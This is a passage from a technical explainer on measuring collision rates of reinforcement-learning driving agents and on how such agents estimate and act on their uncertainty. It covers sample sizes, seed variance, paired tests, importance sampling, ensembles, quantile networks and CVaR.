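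The rule matters most for small tests. In *IntNet*, Parada, Yu and Angeloudis (2026) trained cars that send each other their intentions, using three training seeds and 100 test episodes. With two cars at a junction, the collision rate was 0.0%. Having no collisions in 100 drives is consistent with a true rate as high as about 3%, and even with 300 independent drives the true rate could be as high as 1%.

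### The price of a fine comparison

Telling two agents apart takes more drives than describing one. Suppose their true rates are p₁ and p₂, and each agent completes n drives. The difference between the observed rates then has a standard error (its typical size of chance variation) of

SE = √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)

A test at the 5% level reports a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, so it raises a false alarm in 5% of experiments with equal agents. To detect a real gap in 80% of experiments, which statisticians call 80% power, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors wide. Setting |p₁ − p₂| equal to 2.80 × SE and solving for n gives

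n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 0.2% and 0.4%:

1. The two variance terms are 0.002 × 0.998 = 0.001996 and 0.004 × 0.996 = 0.003984, which add up to 0.00598.
2. The squared gap is 0.002² = 0.000004.
3. The required number is 7.85 × 0.00598 / 0.000004, or about 11,700 independent drives per agent.

With only 1,000 drives per agent, the same approximation gives a power of about 13%, so most such experiments would miss the difference even though one agent crashes twice as often as the other.

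| True collision rates | Independent drives needed per agent |
|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 4% and 2% | 1,140 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,670 |
| 0.4% and 0.2% | 11,700 |
| 0.04% and 0.02% | 117,700 |

In the last three rows, the worse agent has about 47 crashes and the better one about 23. Precision depends on the number of crashes, so comparing a safer pair of agents takes more drives. Larger gaps between agents take fewer drives to detect. Separating the truck's standard DQN agent (4.0%) from the ordinary IQN agent (1.7%) would take about 820 independent drives per agent.

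### Why five seeds on 1,000 scenarios are not 5,000 drives

Hoel and colleagues used five training seeds per agent and 1,000 shared test episodes, but their figures suggest that this should not be counted as 5,000 drives for each agent.

In sparse traffic, the ordinary IQN agent crashed in 10.8 ± 0.2% of episodes. If every drive were independent, the five results would vary by chance with a spread of about √(0.108 × 0.892 / 1,000), or 1.0 percentage point, five times the reported spread. The five policies probably drive almost alike and crash in largely the same episodes, those in which a hidden car arrives at the wrong moment. The ± 0.2 measures how much retraining changes the result on these particular episodes. If all five policies crashed in exactly the same episodes, the 95% interval for new traffic would be about ± 1.9 points, compared with ± 0.9 for 5,000 independent drives.

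The variance of the average over S seeds and E scenarios has roughly three parts:

variance = V(seed) / S + V(scenario) / E + V(rest) / (S × E)

V(seed) measures how much the true collision rates of policies from different training runs vary, V(scenario) measures how much scenarios vary in difficulty, and V(rest) is the remaining variation. Adding scenarios does not reduce the variance due to seeds, or vice versa.

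A result with no crashes is ambiguous in the same way. If five policies complete 1,000 shared scenarios without a crash, the upper limit for their average crash rate is 0.06% if the drives are independent and 0.3% if the policies would all crash in the same scenarios. Neither limit applies to a policy from a new training run. Even if all five runs are good, the true share of bad runs could still be as high as 45%, because five good runs in a row would then occur about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

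*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) illustrates how much the seed can matter. Tetteh and Fleming trained policies in MetaDrive with and without an extra reward from a model that compares camera images with text descriptions. In the hardest setting, they used ten seeds per method and tested each policy on the same 50 scenarios. With the extra reward, the share of episodes whose safety cost exceeded four times the allowed budget fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. Resampling the seeds gave a 95% interval of 3.2 to 21.8 points for the improvement. Treating the 500 episodes per method as independent would have given an interval of about 7 to 17.5 points, little more than half as wide.

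Tetteh and Fleming also trained a second set of policies with the same configuration. The failure rates of the two sets differed by 7 to 8 percentage points in each of the three traffic settings. They conclude that the improvement in the hardest setting is probably real, but that their estimate of its size is imprecise. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) likewise treats the training seed, not the episode, as the independent unit.

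#### Resampling over both

A tester can include both sources of variation with a two-way bootstrap, which creates many artificial repetitions of the experiment from its own results:

1. Make a table with one row per seed and one column per scenario. Enter 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise.
2. Draw five rows at random, allowing repeats.
3. Draw 1,000 columns in the same way, and use them for all the drawn rows.
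4. Calculate the average of the resulting table.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

To compare two agents, the tester uses the same drawn columns for both, so that both face the same scenarios. With only five seeds, the tester can learn little about unusual training runs. When the table has no crashes, the method always gives an interval from zero to zero, so the tester still needs the rule of three.

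The test scenes must also be independent of one another, but benchmarks often cut several from one recorded drive, with the same weather and the same stretch of road. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) therefore computes one interval by resampling single scenes and another by resampling whole recordings, and marks a change as unsupported if either interval includes zero. Other teams had already trained and released the policies it tests, so the intervals don't cover variation from retraining.

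### Comparing agents on identical scenarios

Shared scenarios make the count of independent drives smaller, but they help with comparisons. Suppose policies A and B each drive the same 1,000 scenarios, with these invented results:

| | B crashes | B does not crash |
|---|---|---|
| A crashes | 8 | 12 |
| A does not crash | 2 | 978 |

Policy A crashes 20 times and policy B 10 times. A test that ignores the pairing gives a p-value of 0.066, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the policies were equally safe.

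McNemar's test uses only the 14 scenarios in which the outcomes differ. If the policies were equally safe, each of these would be as likely to go against A as against B, like a coin toss. Twelve of them went against A. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

2 × (1 + 14 + 91) / 2¹⁴ = 0.013

where 1, 14 and 91 are the numbers of ways in which 0, 1 or 2 of the 14 scenarios can go against B. The same crash totals now count as fairly strong evidence, because the eight scenarios that defeated both policies no longer add noise.

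Pairing helps only if the two policies tend to crash in the same scenarios. If A and B had never crashed in the same scenario, the scenarios in which only one of them crashed would have split 20 to 10, and the p-value would have been 0.099. Pairing suits the truck's test well because every agent faces the same crossing traffic. But the published tables give only averages, so a reader cannot tell which episodes ended in a crash.

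Pairing also requires a simulator that can reproduce the same run. Tetteh and Fleming found that MetaDrive can change the traffic at each restart even when the scenario seed stays the same, so they fixed the traffic and started a fresh simulator for every episode. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) reports that repeated runs of one CARLA scenario with the same seed produced driving scores of either 53.7 or 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics engine's results diverged. In that case, a yes-or-no crash measure would have given the same result each time, even though the score varied.

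McNemar's test compares two trained policies, so a claim about training methods needs a comparison across seeds. *MOVER* (2026), which evaluates a driving planner on 220 Bench2Drive routes, subtracts the control's result from the planner's for each of three seeds, then calculates an interval from the three differences. With only three seeds, the 95% interval extends 2.5 standard deviations to each side of the average, compared with 1.2 for five seeds.

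Testing many pairs of agents also produces false positives. The 22 agent settings in the truck's dense-traffic results form 231 pairs. If all the agents were equally safe, testing each pair at the 5% level would still report about a dozen differences. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) uses paired tests with Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

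### What driving papers from 2026 report

Paired comparisons still require repeated training runs. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) uses three evaluation seeds on each of 20 routes and finds an average gain of 0.63 points in driving score, with a p-value of 0.016. Evaluation seeds change only the test drive, so the p-value does not show that a newly trained policy would gain as much.

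A gain in benchmark score can also be much more certain than a change in collisions. In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026), an added planning step raised the driving score on 220 routes by 13.6 points, with an interval of 10.1 to 17.2. Collisions fell from 117 to 97. If collisions were independent events, the interval for that change would run from 49 fewer to 9 more. The improved planner also drove further, so collisions per kilometre fell proportionally more, by 31%, with a corresponding interval of 10% to 48%. Both collision intervals are probably too narrow, because several collisions can come from the same route.

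Some reported numbers don't fit the stated test. Honda and colleagues describe five seeds with ten drives each, but collision rates from 50 drives must be multiples of 0.02. Their results include 0.03 and 0.87, which fit 30 drives. One crash in 30 drives has an exact confidence interval of 0.1% to 17%, so the 3% collision rate of their racing policy on the smallest track is very uncertain. Parada and colleagues report their crash-free result as 0.0 ± 0.12%, although a single crash in 300 drives would have raised the average to 0.33%.

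*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) reports that a filter for unsafe actions cut the average collision rate in highway-env from 8.2% to 0.7%. The paper gives neither the number of seeds nor the number of test drives. One entry is 0.0005 ± 0.009, and at a rate of 0.0005 it takes about 2,000 drives to expect one crash. Because rates cannot be negative, a standard deviation 18 times the average would require hundreds of separate runs, but the paper mentions a limited number of seeds.

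| Study | Size of the test | Treatment of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Honda and colleagues | 5 training seeds stated, 10 drives each | Standard deviation for returns, none for collision rates |
| Parada and colleagues | 3 training seeds, 100 drives | Standard deviation |
| Tetteh and Fleming, MetaDrive | 3, 5 or 10 training seeds, 50 drives each | Resampling of seeds |
| *MOVER* | 3 training seeds, 220 routes each | Paired intervals over seeds |
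| *Dreaming Across Towns* | 60 drives per seed in each town | Intervals over seeds |
| *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* | 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar drives per configuration | Paired tests with correction |
| *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* | 220 routes | Paired resampling and sign tests |
| *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning* | 20 routes, 3 evaluation seeds each | Paired test by route |
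| Tomashevskiy | Not stated | Standard deviation |

None of the tests with a stated size reaches the 1,140 independent drives per agent needed to distinguish collision rates of 4% and 2% without pairing. This is partly because simulating camera images is slow. Xie and Liu, who simulate vehicles only as points, could run 80,000 test drives.

### Testing rare crashes more often

Even 80,000 drives are too few to measure the crash rate of a vehicle that crashes as rarely as a good human driver. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that a meaningful crash rate requires billions of miles of driving, which is impractical even in simulation. Importance sampling shortens the test by making dangerous situations more frequent and then correcting the measured crash rate for their true frequency.

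Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. I(x) is 1 if the policy crashes and 0 otherwise. After n test drives drawn from q, the estimated crash rate in real traffic is

estimate = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Each drive has weight p/q. On average, the weights exactly cancel the distortion, as long as every scenario in which the policy could crash has some chance of appearing in the test.

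Suppose that another car cuts in sharply on one drive in 1,000, and that the policy crashes in 5% of these cases and never otherwise. The true rate is 5 crashes per 100,000 drives. A tester now runs 2,000 drives and puts a cut-in into half of them:

1. The weight of a drive with a cut-in is 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002.
2. About 50 of the 1,000 cut-ins end in a crash.
3. The estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 2,000 = 0.00005, or 5 per 100,000.

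The 95% interval is about 3.6 to 6.4 per 100,000. Ordinary testing would need about a million drives for the same precision.

The method's weakness is that p may be wrong. If sharp cut-ins happen on one drive in 200, the true crash rate is 25 per 100,000, and the estimate is five times too low. More test drives would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. The estimate is also sensitive to unexpected crashes that don't involve a cut-in. An ordinary drive has a weight of 0.999 / 0.5, or about 2, so a single such crash would raise the estimate from 5 to about 105 per 100,000. Until one occurs, the interval does not reflect that possibility. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that more than 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, so a test that concentrates on dramatic situations could easily miss an important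 cause.

#### From aggressive traffic to learned traffic

An early way to build the harder test was to make all the surrounding drivers more aggressive. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) did this and converted the results to a crash rate for natural traffic.

In a long drive, the weight that corrects for changes to other vehicles' behavior is a product with one factor for each altered move. If a test makes each of ten moves ten times more likely, the weight is one ten-billionth, and a few drives with fewer alterations can dominate the estimate. It is better to alter only the moves that matter. In a 2023 *Nature* study, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding vehicles to choose when to make such moves. Their method, dense reinforcement learning, removes uneventful stretches from the training data so that the network learns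 only from safety-critical states. They reported that it made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

In their 2026 framework, Liu and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, propose a test that uses this idea and is run by independent assessors. A vehicle first has to pass set scenarios, much like those in a human driving test. It then drives in simulated traffic based on recorded driving, where importance sampling makes dangerous encounters more frequent. The assessor needs no access to the vehicle's software.

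*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a self-driving truck system in highway cut-ins, with errors added to its estimate of the other vehicle's position. Two learned sampling methods found failures where ordinary random testing found none. Estimating the failure rate is harder than finding failures because it also requires correct weights. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guaranteed error bound for a limited number of tests. Such a bound accounts for sampling error but not for errors in the traffic model.

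The model has to be realistic about what happens during a crash as well as how often dangers arise. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) criticises simulated crashes in which the other driver stays aggressive to the end and never makes an emergency response. A policy may fail against such a driver but be safe with a person who brakes, so the test would overstate its crash rate. The paper uses records of real crashes to guide the simulated drivers.

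*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) measures how much of the space of possible scenarios is dangerous for a vehicle, without using traffic probabilities. It argues that, for highly automated vehicles, this measure ranks two systems in approximately the same way as their crash rates would. The rankings can still differ if the systems fail in different scenarios. Suppose one vehicle crashes in 1% of possible scenarios, which make up one real drive in 1,000, and another crashes in 2% of them, which make up one real drive in 10,000. The first vehicle has the smaller dangerous region but crashes ten times as often.

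## How an agent estimates its uncertainty and acts on it

An agent has to estimate its uncertainty in each state before it acts, whereas its crash rate can be measured over thousands of test drives. It can estimate uncertainty either by comparing the predictions of several networks or by using a network that predicts more than an average.

### Networks that learn from different samples

A bootstrapped ensemble is a group of networks that learn the same task from different samples of the same data. As Kahn and colleagues describe it, the developer trains each network on n records drawn at random, with repeats allowed, from a data set of n. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the records. The networks still agree where records are plentiful, but their outputs differ where records are few, because only some networks have learned from them. Hoel and colleagues use a version that works during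 training, adding each new experience to each network's memory with a probability of one half.

For K networks, the agent chooses the action with the highest mean Q-value and uses the variance as its uncertainty:

mean = (1/K) Σ Qₖ(s, a)

variance = (1/K) Σ (Qₖ(s, a) − mean)²

Suppose five networks each estimate the value of the action "go" for a truck at the stop line, once with a car approaching at an ordinary speed and once with a car approaching faster than any in training.

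| Network | Ordinary car | Speeding car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Mean | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Variance | 0.08 | 3.94 |

For the ordinary car, the deviations from the mean are −0.2, 0.2, 0, 0.4 and −0.4. Their squares add up to 0.40, and dividing by 5 gives a variance of 0.08. An agent that looked only at the means would treat both cars alike. The truck experiment's epistemic threshold of 1.0 is a standard deviation, so it allows a variance of up to 1.0. With that threshold, an agent would pull out in front of the ordinary car but switch to its backup policy for the speeding one.

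The variance depends on the size of the rewards, so a threshold chosen for one task does not carry over to another. Multiplying every reward by 10, for example, would raise the variance a hundredfold. An earlier highway study, *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2020), instead divides the standard deviation by the mean. This gives 4% for the ordinary car and 31% for the speeding one, and rescaling the rewards would not change either figure. The ratio works on a highway, where the agent earns a positive reward every second. At the junction, returns can be positive or negative, and if the mean were near zero, even a small disagreement would produce a very large ratio.

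Disagreement between the networks in an ensemble measures epistemic uncertainty, but the estimate is crude when the ensemble is small. If the networks' outputs follow a normal distribution, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 70% with five networks, 47% with ten and 20% with fifty. Kahn and colleagues used 50 networks in simulation but only five on their real robots, which had to decide in real time.

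A larger ensemble doesn't help if every network makes the same mistake. The networks usually share a design and most of their data, so they may agree on a wrong extrapolation. Their disagreement also can't reflect anything missing from their inputs. The truck's inputs contain positions, speeds and headings, so black ice would not raise its uncertainty until it had changed how the vehicles moved.

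Lütjens and colleagues object to measuring the uncertainty of Q-values because a Q-value mixes several objectives. The variance is also high when the networks all predict a safe crossing but give different estimates of how long it will take. Like Kahn and colleagues, Lütjens and colleagues therefore train their networks to predict the probability of a collision and measure only how much those predictions vary across networks.

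### Dropout after training

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units in a network on each pass. Developers normally use it only in training, to keep the network from relying too much on particular units. If they leave it on after training, the same input gives a slightly different output on each pass, and the spread of the outputs serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Dropout requires only one trained network, but Kahn and colleagues warn that it underestimates uncertainty. Lütjens and colleagues suggest this may be one reason their agent's uncertainty estimate barely rose when pedestrians behaved in a new way. Both teams combine dropout with an ensemble. Lütjens and colleagues run each of five networks 20 times per decision, producing 100 predictions in an average of 32 milliseconds on a small rented server.

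Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, apply dropout to a policy that outputs a probability for every action. A simple spread would be misleading here, because the policy may give two actions equal probability simply because they are equally good. They use the difference

H(average of πₖ) − average of H(πₖ)

where πₖ is the set of action probabilities on pass k. H is entropy, which is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely. Suppose there are two actions, braking and accelerating. If two passes both give 50% to each, the average has an entropy of 1 bit and so does each pass, so the difference is zero. If one pass is certain about braking and the other about accelerating, the average again has an entropy of 1 bit, but each pass has none. The difference is then 1 bit,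 all of it disagreement.

Marvi and colleagues add the standard deviation of the network's value estimates to this figure. The two terms have different units, so the size of the rewards affects which one dominates the sum.

### Adding a fixed random network

Bootstrapping relies on differences in the data, which may be too small to make the networks disagree in unfamiliar states. Hoel and colleagues therefore give each network a partner that never learns:

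Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + β pₖ(s, a)

Training adjusts fₖ, while pₖ keeps its random starting weights, and β sets how much influence pₖ has. The function pₖ is called a randomised prior function (RPF), which is why the truck experiment's agents are called RPF agents.

Suppose the data in a familiar state support a value of 6. The fixed part adds 3 in one network and −2 in another. Training moves the learned parts to 3 and 8, so both sums equal 6. In an unfamiliar state, the fixed parts might be 5 and −4 while the learned parts stay near 4 and 7. The sums are then 9 and 3, because the learned parts were not trained to compensate for the fixed ones in that state. The difference between the sums is again an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

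If β is too small, the networks hardly disagree even in unfamiliar states, and if it is too large, the learned parts cannot easily cancel the fixed ones. Hoel and colleagues chose 300 at the junction and 50 on the highway. As β rose from 0 to 1,000, the average crossing time grew by about half, from 29.4 to 44.6 seconds, though they describe the effect of β on driving in familiar traffic as relatively small. The collision rate was 3.0% at β = 0, 1.5% at β = 300 and 1.8% at β = 1,000.

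These agents also use the disagreement among their networks to explore. At the start of each training episode, the agent picks one network at random and follows it until the episode ends. If that network overvalues an untested action, the agent will try it, and all the networks can be trained on the result.

### Learning the whole range of returns

None of these methods shows how much the outcome depends on chance. Every member of an ensemble could estimate the value of "go" at 6.5 even if one attempt in ten ends in a crash. Distributional methods learn the distribution of possible returns as well as the average. The truck's agent, an implicit quantile network (IQN), takes the state and a number τ between 0 and 1 and outputs Z_τ(s, a), the return that the agent will fall below with probability τ.

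The training rule weights overestimates by 1 − τ and underestimates by τ. For τ = 0.1, overestimates therefore count nine times as much as underestimates, which pushes the estimate down towards the worst tenth of returns. In the truck experiment, the rule also squares errors of up to 10 points. This pulls estimates towards the average, so they are probably less extreme than true quantiles.

After training, the agent estimates aleatoric uncertainty by calculating the variance of the returns at 32 evenly spaced values of τ. In one test situation, a car approached the junction slowly behind another that had just turned off. The agent predicted that the second car would turn too, so "go" had the highest average value, but the car drove straight on. The variance for "go" was 12.0, which is a standard deviation of about 3.5, so any threshold σₐ below that would have stopped the truck.

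The thresholds are easier to interpret as crash probabilities. Suppose "go" leads to either a crossing or a crash in 4 seconds, so the return is 8.1 or −8.1. With exact quantiles, the truck would then stop when the chance of a crash exceeds about 3.5% for a threshold of 3.0, 1.5% for a threshold of 2.0 and 0.4% for a threshold of 1.0.

However, variance can be high even when there is no danger. If the truck is equally likely to cross in 2 or 20 seconds and has no chance of crashing, the return is 9.0 or 3.6, and its variance of 7.4 exceeds a threshold of 2.0. Some of the waiting that strict thresholds cause may therefore come from uncertainty about delay. Variance can also be low when there is danger, since it is zero if a crash is certain.

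Distributional methods can also fail to signal uncertainty in unfamiliar states. Kahn and colleagues point out that a network trained to output a variance learns it only for the data it has seen, so it may output a low variance for a state unlike that data.

### Ensemble Quantile Networks

Hoel and colleagues' main proposal combines the quantile network with the fixed random partner:

Z_{k,τ}(s, a) = f_{k,τ}(s, a) + β p_{k,τ}(s, a)

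Each of the ten networks now estimates a full range of returns. The agent calculates two variances from the same outputs:

- aleatoric: average over the networks for each quantile, then take the variance over the quantiles
- epistemic: average over the quantiles for each network, then take the variance over the networks

Three invented networks with four quantiles each show the difference.

| Network | Lowest quarter | Second | Third | Highest | Mean |
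|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −8 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 3.0 |
| B | −5 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 4.5 |
| C | −2 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Mean | −5 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 4.5 |

The variance is 30.25 along the bottom row (a standard deviation of 5.5) and 1.5 down the last column (a standard deviation of 1.2). The networks agree fairly well that the outcome depends on chance, and more training would not help much.

The epistemic formula compares only the networks' average predictions, so it can miss differences in the risk they predict. If one network predicts 5 in every quarter and another predicts −7, 9, 9 and 9, both averages are 5 and the epistemic uncertainty is zero, even though only the second predicts a crash.

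Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, test two formulas that solve this problem. The first is the Wasserstein distance, which averages the gaps between the two networks' quantiles. Here it is (12 + 4 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 6. The second compares only each network's worst predicted outcomes, here 5 and −7. To save computation, their networks share the layers that process camera and lidar input and differ only in their final parts, called heads. The drawback is that information the shared layers discard cannot make the heads' predictions differ.

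### Evidence from a single network

An evidential network estimates epistemic uncertainty in one pass, without dropout or an ensemble. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, use one to predict whether a robot arm's next action will lead to a safety violation. It outputs four numbers. The first, m, is the predicted risk on a scale that a later step converts into a probability. The second, ν, expresses how much evidence supports m. The other two, here called a and b, describe the noise in the training targets, whose expected variance is b / (a − 1). This noise term is an aleatoric estimate, while the epistemic uncertainty is

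b / (ν(a − 1))

The formula works like the variance of an average, which equals the variance of a single observation divided by the number of observations. With a noise variance of 1, the uncertainty is 0.05 if ν is 20, and 2 if ν is 0.5.

Training penalises the network for assigning strong evidence to a prediction that is far from the target. But the penalty applies only to training examples, so nothing directly makes ν small for inputs unlike any of them. Shithil and Liu nevertheless report that the method's uncertainty estimates were better calibrated than those from dropout and ensembles on their tasks.

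| Estimator | What it measures | Computation in the named study |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped ensemble | Epistemic | Kahn and colleagues: 5 or 50 networks, combined with dropout |
| Dropout after training | Epistemic, often too low | Marvi and colleagues: 1 network, 5 passes |
| Ensemble with fixed random networks | Epistemic | Hoel and colleagues: 10 learned networks and 10 fixed ones |
| Quantile network | Aleatoric | Hoel and colleagues: 1 network, 32 quantiles |
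| Ensemble Quantile Networks | Both, separately | Hoel and colleagues: 10 learned networks and 10 fixed ones, 32 quantiles each |
| Evidential network | Epistemic, with a separate noise term | Shithil and Liu: 1 network, 1 pass |

### Adding uncertainty to the cost of an action

An uncertainty estimate affects an agent's behavior only if a decision rule uses it. In the sparse-traffic test, the truck's ordinary IQN agent correctly estimated a small chance of a crash behind the blind corner but still drove at full speed.

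Kahn and colleagues build caution into the predicted probability of a collision. Their network first outputs an unrestricted number f, which the sigmoid function L(y) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʸ) converts into a probability. The cautious version is

P̃ = L(E[f] + λ√Var[f])

where the mean and variance come from the ensemble and its dropout passes, and λ sets the degree of caution. The robot then chooses the movement with the lowest total cost:

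cost = task cost + P̃ × c × speed²

The constant c sets how much a collision matters compared with the task. Because the robot's speed is squared, halving it cuts the collision part of the cost to a quarter, even if P̃ stays the same.

The agent has to account for variance before applying the sigmoid, because the sigmoid flattens differences near 0 and 1. Suppose two networks output −11 and −5, which have a mean of −8 and a standard deviation of 3. The sigmoid converts these outputs to probabilities of 0.002% and 0.67%. Both look safe, and their mean plus two standard deviations is only 1.0%. If the agent instead adds two standard deviations before applying the sigmoid, it gets L(−8 + 6) = L(−2), or 11.9%.

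This difference is large enough to change how fast the robot drives. Suppose the task cost is the squared difference between the robot's speed and a desired speed v*, c is 10, and P̃ is the same at every speed. The optimal speed is then v* / (1 + 10P̃). The robot drives at 91% of its desired speed when P̃ is 1.0%, and at 46% when P̃ is 11.9%.

The rule depends heavily on the estimate. Kahn and colleagues note that overly optimistic estimates can lead to severe crashes, while overly pessimistic ones keep the robot permanently slow.

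Slowing down is also not always safe. A vehicle that brakes on a motorway because it is uncertain may create the danger it wants to avoid. Lütjens and colleagues therefore leave speed out of the uncertainty penalty. Their agent compares 11 short movements in different directions and picks the one with the lowest value of

λᵥ Var(P) + λ_c E(P) + λ_g t

where P is the predicted probability of a collision and t is the estimated time to the goal. The weights at the end of training are 200, 25 and 2.

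Suppose that going straight ahead at walking pace has a mean collision probability of 5% with a variance of 0.03, and takes 6 seconds to reach the goal. A detour has a mean of 8% with a variance of 0.001, and takes 7 seconds. Adding the weighted variance, mean and time gives a cost of 6 + 1.25 + 12 = 19.25 for the straight path and 0.2 + 2 + 14 = 16.2 for the detour, so the agent takes the detour even though its predicted risk is higher. Without the variance term, the costs would be 13.25 and 16, and the agent would go straight.

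This formula takes the variance of the probabilities themselves, so Kahn and colleagues' warning applies to it. The two networks that output −11 and −5 would add only about 0.002 to the cost. The penalty works when some networks predict a collision and others predict none, but it misses disagreement between very small probabilities.

Lütjens and colleagues raise λᵥ steadily from −50,000 to 200 during training. Negative values reward the agent for uncertain movements, so it explores first and becomes cautious later, using the same uncertainty estimate for both.

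### Thresholds and backup policies

The truck's combined agent applies the threshold rule from the first section to both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. It follows its own choice only if the aleatoric standard deviation is below σₐ and the epistemic standard deviation is below σₑ.

The highway study uses a more selective rule. Hoel and colleagues remove every action whose uncertainty exceeds a limit and let the agent choose the best of the rest. The truck stays in its lane and brakes at 4 m/s² only if no action is left. In familiar traffic, the standard deviation of the Q-values settled at about 1% of their mean, so they set the limit at 2%.

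In one example of the rule, a car approaches from behind in the next lane at 55 m/s, though no car in training drove faster than 35 m/s. The agent valued overtaking most highly, but its uncertainty was above 2.5% for changing lanes and about 1.5% for staying in the lane and braking gently. The agent's truck waited, let the car pass and then overtook. A standard DQN agent changed lanes and caused a crash. A slightly higher limit of 3% might have allowed the lane change.

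In another case, a car stood still in the truck's lane, and slower traffic blocked the way around it. The truck was moving at 25 m/s and could detect the car from 200 metres. It would have needed 312 metres to stop with gentle braking at 1 m/s², but only 78 with hard braking. The uncertainty passed the limit as soon as the car came within range, and the truck stopped in time. Each of these cases is a single demonstration of the rule, so they don't show how often it works.

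The method needs a backup policy that is safe in every state where it might take over, and at the junction this isn't always possible. Once the truck is too close to stop, the backup policy takes the agent's chosen action, so a warning has no effect.

A backup policy can also leave the truck stuck. If the crossing traffic is unfamiliar because every car is fast, waiting doesn't make it more familiar, and the truck may stay at the stop line until time runs out. Lütjens and colleagues add that a sudden switch to a safety controller can be uncomfortable for passengers and hard for others to predict. Hoel and colleagues suggest a continuous measure of confidence for more advanced backup systems. With the highway figures, this measure would be 1 at an uncertainty of 1%, 0.5 at 1.5% and 0 at 2%.

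### Maximising the mean of the worst outcomes

Training on the worst share α of outcomes, as some of the truck's IQN agents did, takes account of chance without any backup policy. These agents maximise the conditional value at risk, or CVaR:

CVaR_α(Z) = average of Z_τ for τ between 0 and α

At α = 1 this is the ordinary average. In the invented example from the first section, "go" earns 8.1 in 90% of outcomes and −8.1 in the 10% that crash, while "stop" safely earns 5.4, so "go" has the higher average. At α = 0.5, the worst half of the outcomes of "go" consists of the 10% that crash and 40% that succeed, so its value is (0.1 × −8.1 + 0.4 × 8.1) / 0.5 = 4.9. The agent therefore chooses "stop", as it would for any α below about 0.59.

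An agent can be trained to maximize its average return and then made more cautious by lowering α. According to Hoel and colleagues, Bernhard and colleagues did this in 2019 and reported fewer collisions at a junction. Hoel and colleagues argue that this can lead to arbitrary choices, because the learned distribution describes what happens if the agent keeps making its old, less cautious choices.

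They show this with two states. The payoffs below reproduce the thresholds and results they give:

- In state 1, the agent can finish with 0 points or move on to state 2.
- In state 2, it can take 1 point for certain or toss a coin for −1 or 5 points.

An agent that maximises its average score moves on and tosses the coin, which is worth 2 points on average. The mean of the worst fraction α of the coin's outcomes is −1 for α up to 0.5 and 5 − 3/α for larger α. This mean is less than the certain 1 point when α is below 0.75, so a cautious agent with such an α should take the certain point.

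If the agent trains at α = 0.5, it learns that it will take the certain point in state 2, so moving on from state 1 is worth 1 point, which is better than the 0 points for finishing in state 1. But if it trains on the average and lowers α to 0.5 afterwards, its estimate for moving on is still based on taking the coin toss. The worst half of the coin toss outcomes is −1, so the agent finishes in state 1 with 0 points to avoid a gamble that it would have refused in state 2. This happens whenever α is lowered below 0.6.

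Each level of caution therefore needs its own training run, which takes about a day for the truck's IQN agent, while an operator can change a threshold at any time.

Yet thresholds have the same problem in the two-state example. The coin toss has a variance of 9, so an agent with a limit below 9 would call its backup policy in state 1, even if the backup would have removed the gamble in state 2. If the backup chose to finish, the agent would again get 0 points. At the junction the harm is smaller, because a truck that begins to slow down can choose "go" a second later, but the inconsistency may still cause unnecessary delay.

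### Asking an expert during training

Abouelazm and colleagues use uncertainty to decide when a learning agent needs help from an expert. The agent practises in CARLA at junctions without traffic lights. It uses a camera and lidar, and chooses only the acceleration. The expert is CARLA's rule-based driver, which receives exact information about the traffic.

The agent asks for advice when either kind of uncertainty exceeds a chosen percentile of its recent values. A fixed threshold would be hard to set because typical uncertainty changes during training. But a percentile threshold is only relative to recent driving. If it were set at the 90th percentile and uncertainty had levelled off, each kind would still trigger advice on about 10% of steps, however well the agent drove.

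The expert then drives for several steps, after which the agent must drive alone for a while. The shared memory stores both the expert's and the agent's driving under the same reward, so the agent can learn to outperform the expert. After training, the agent drives without the expert.

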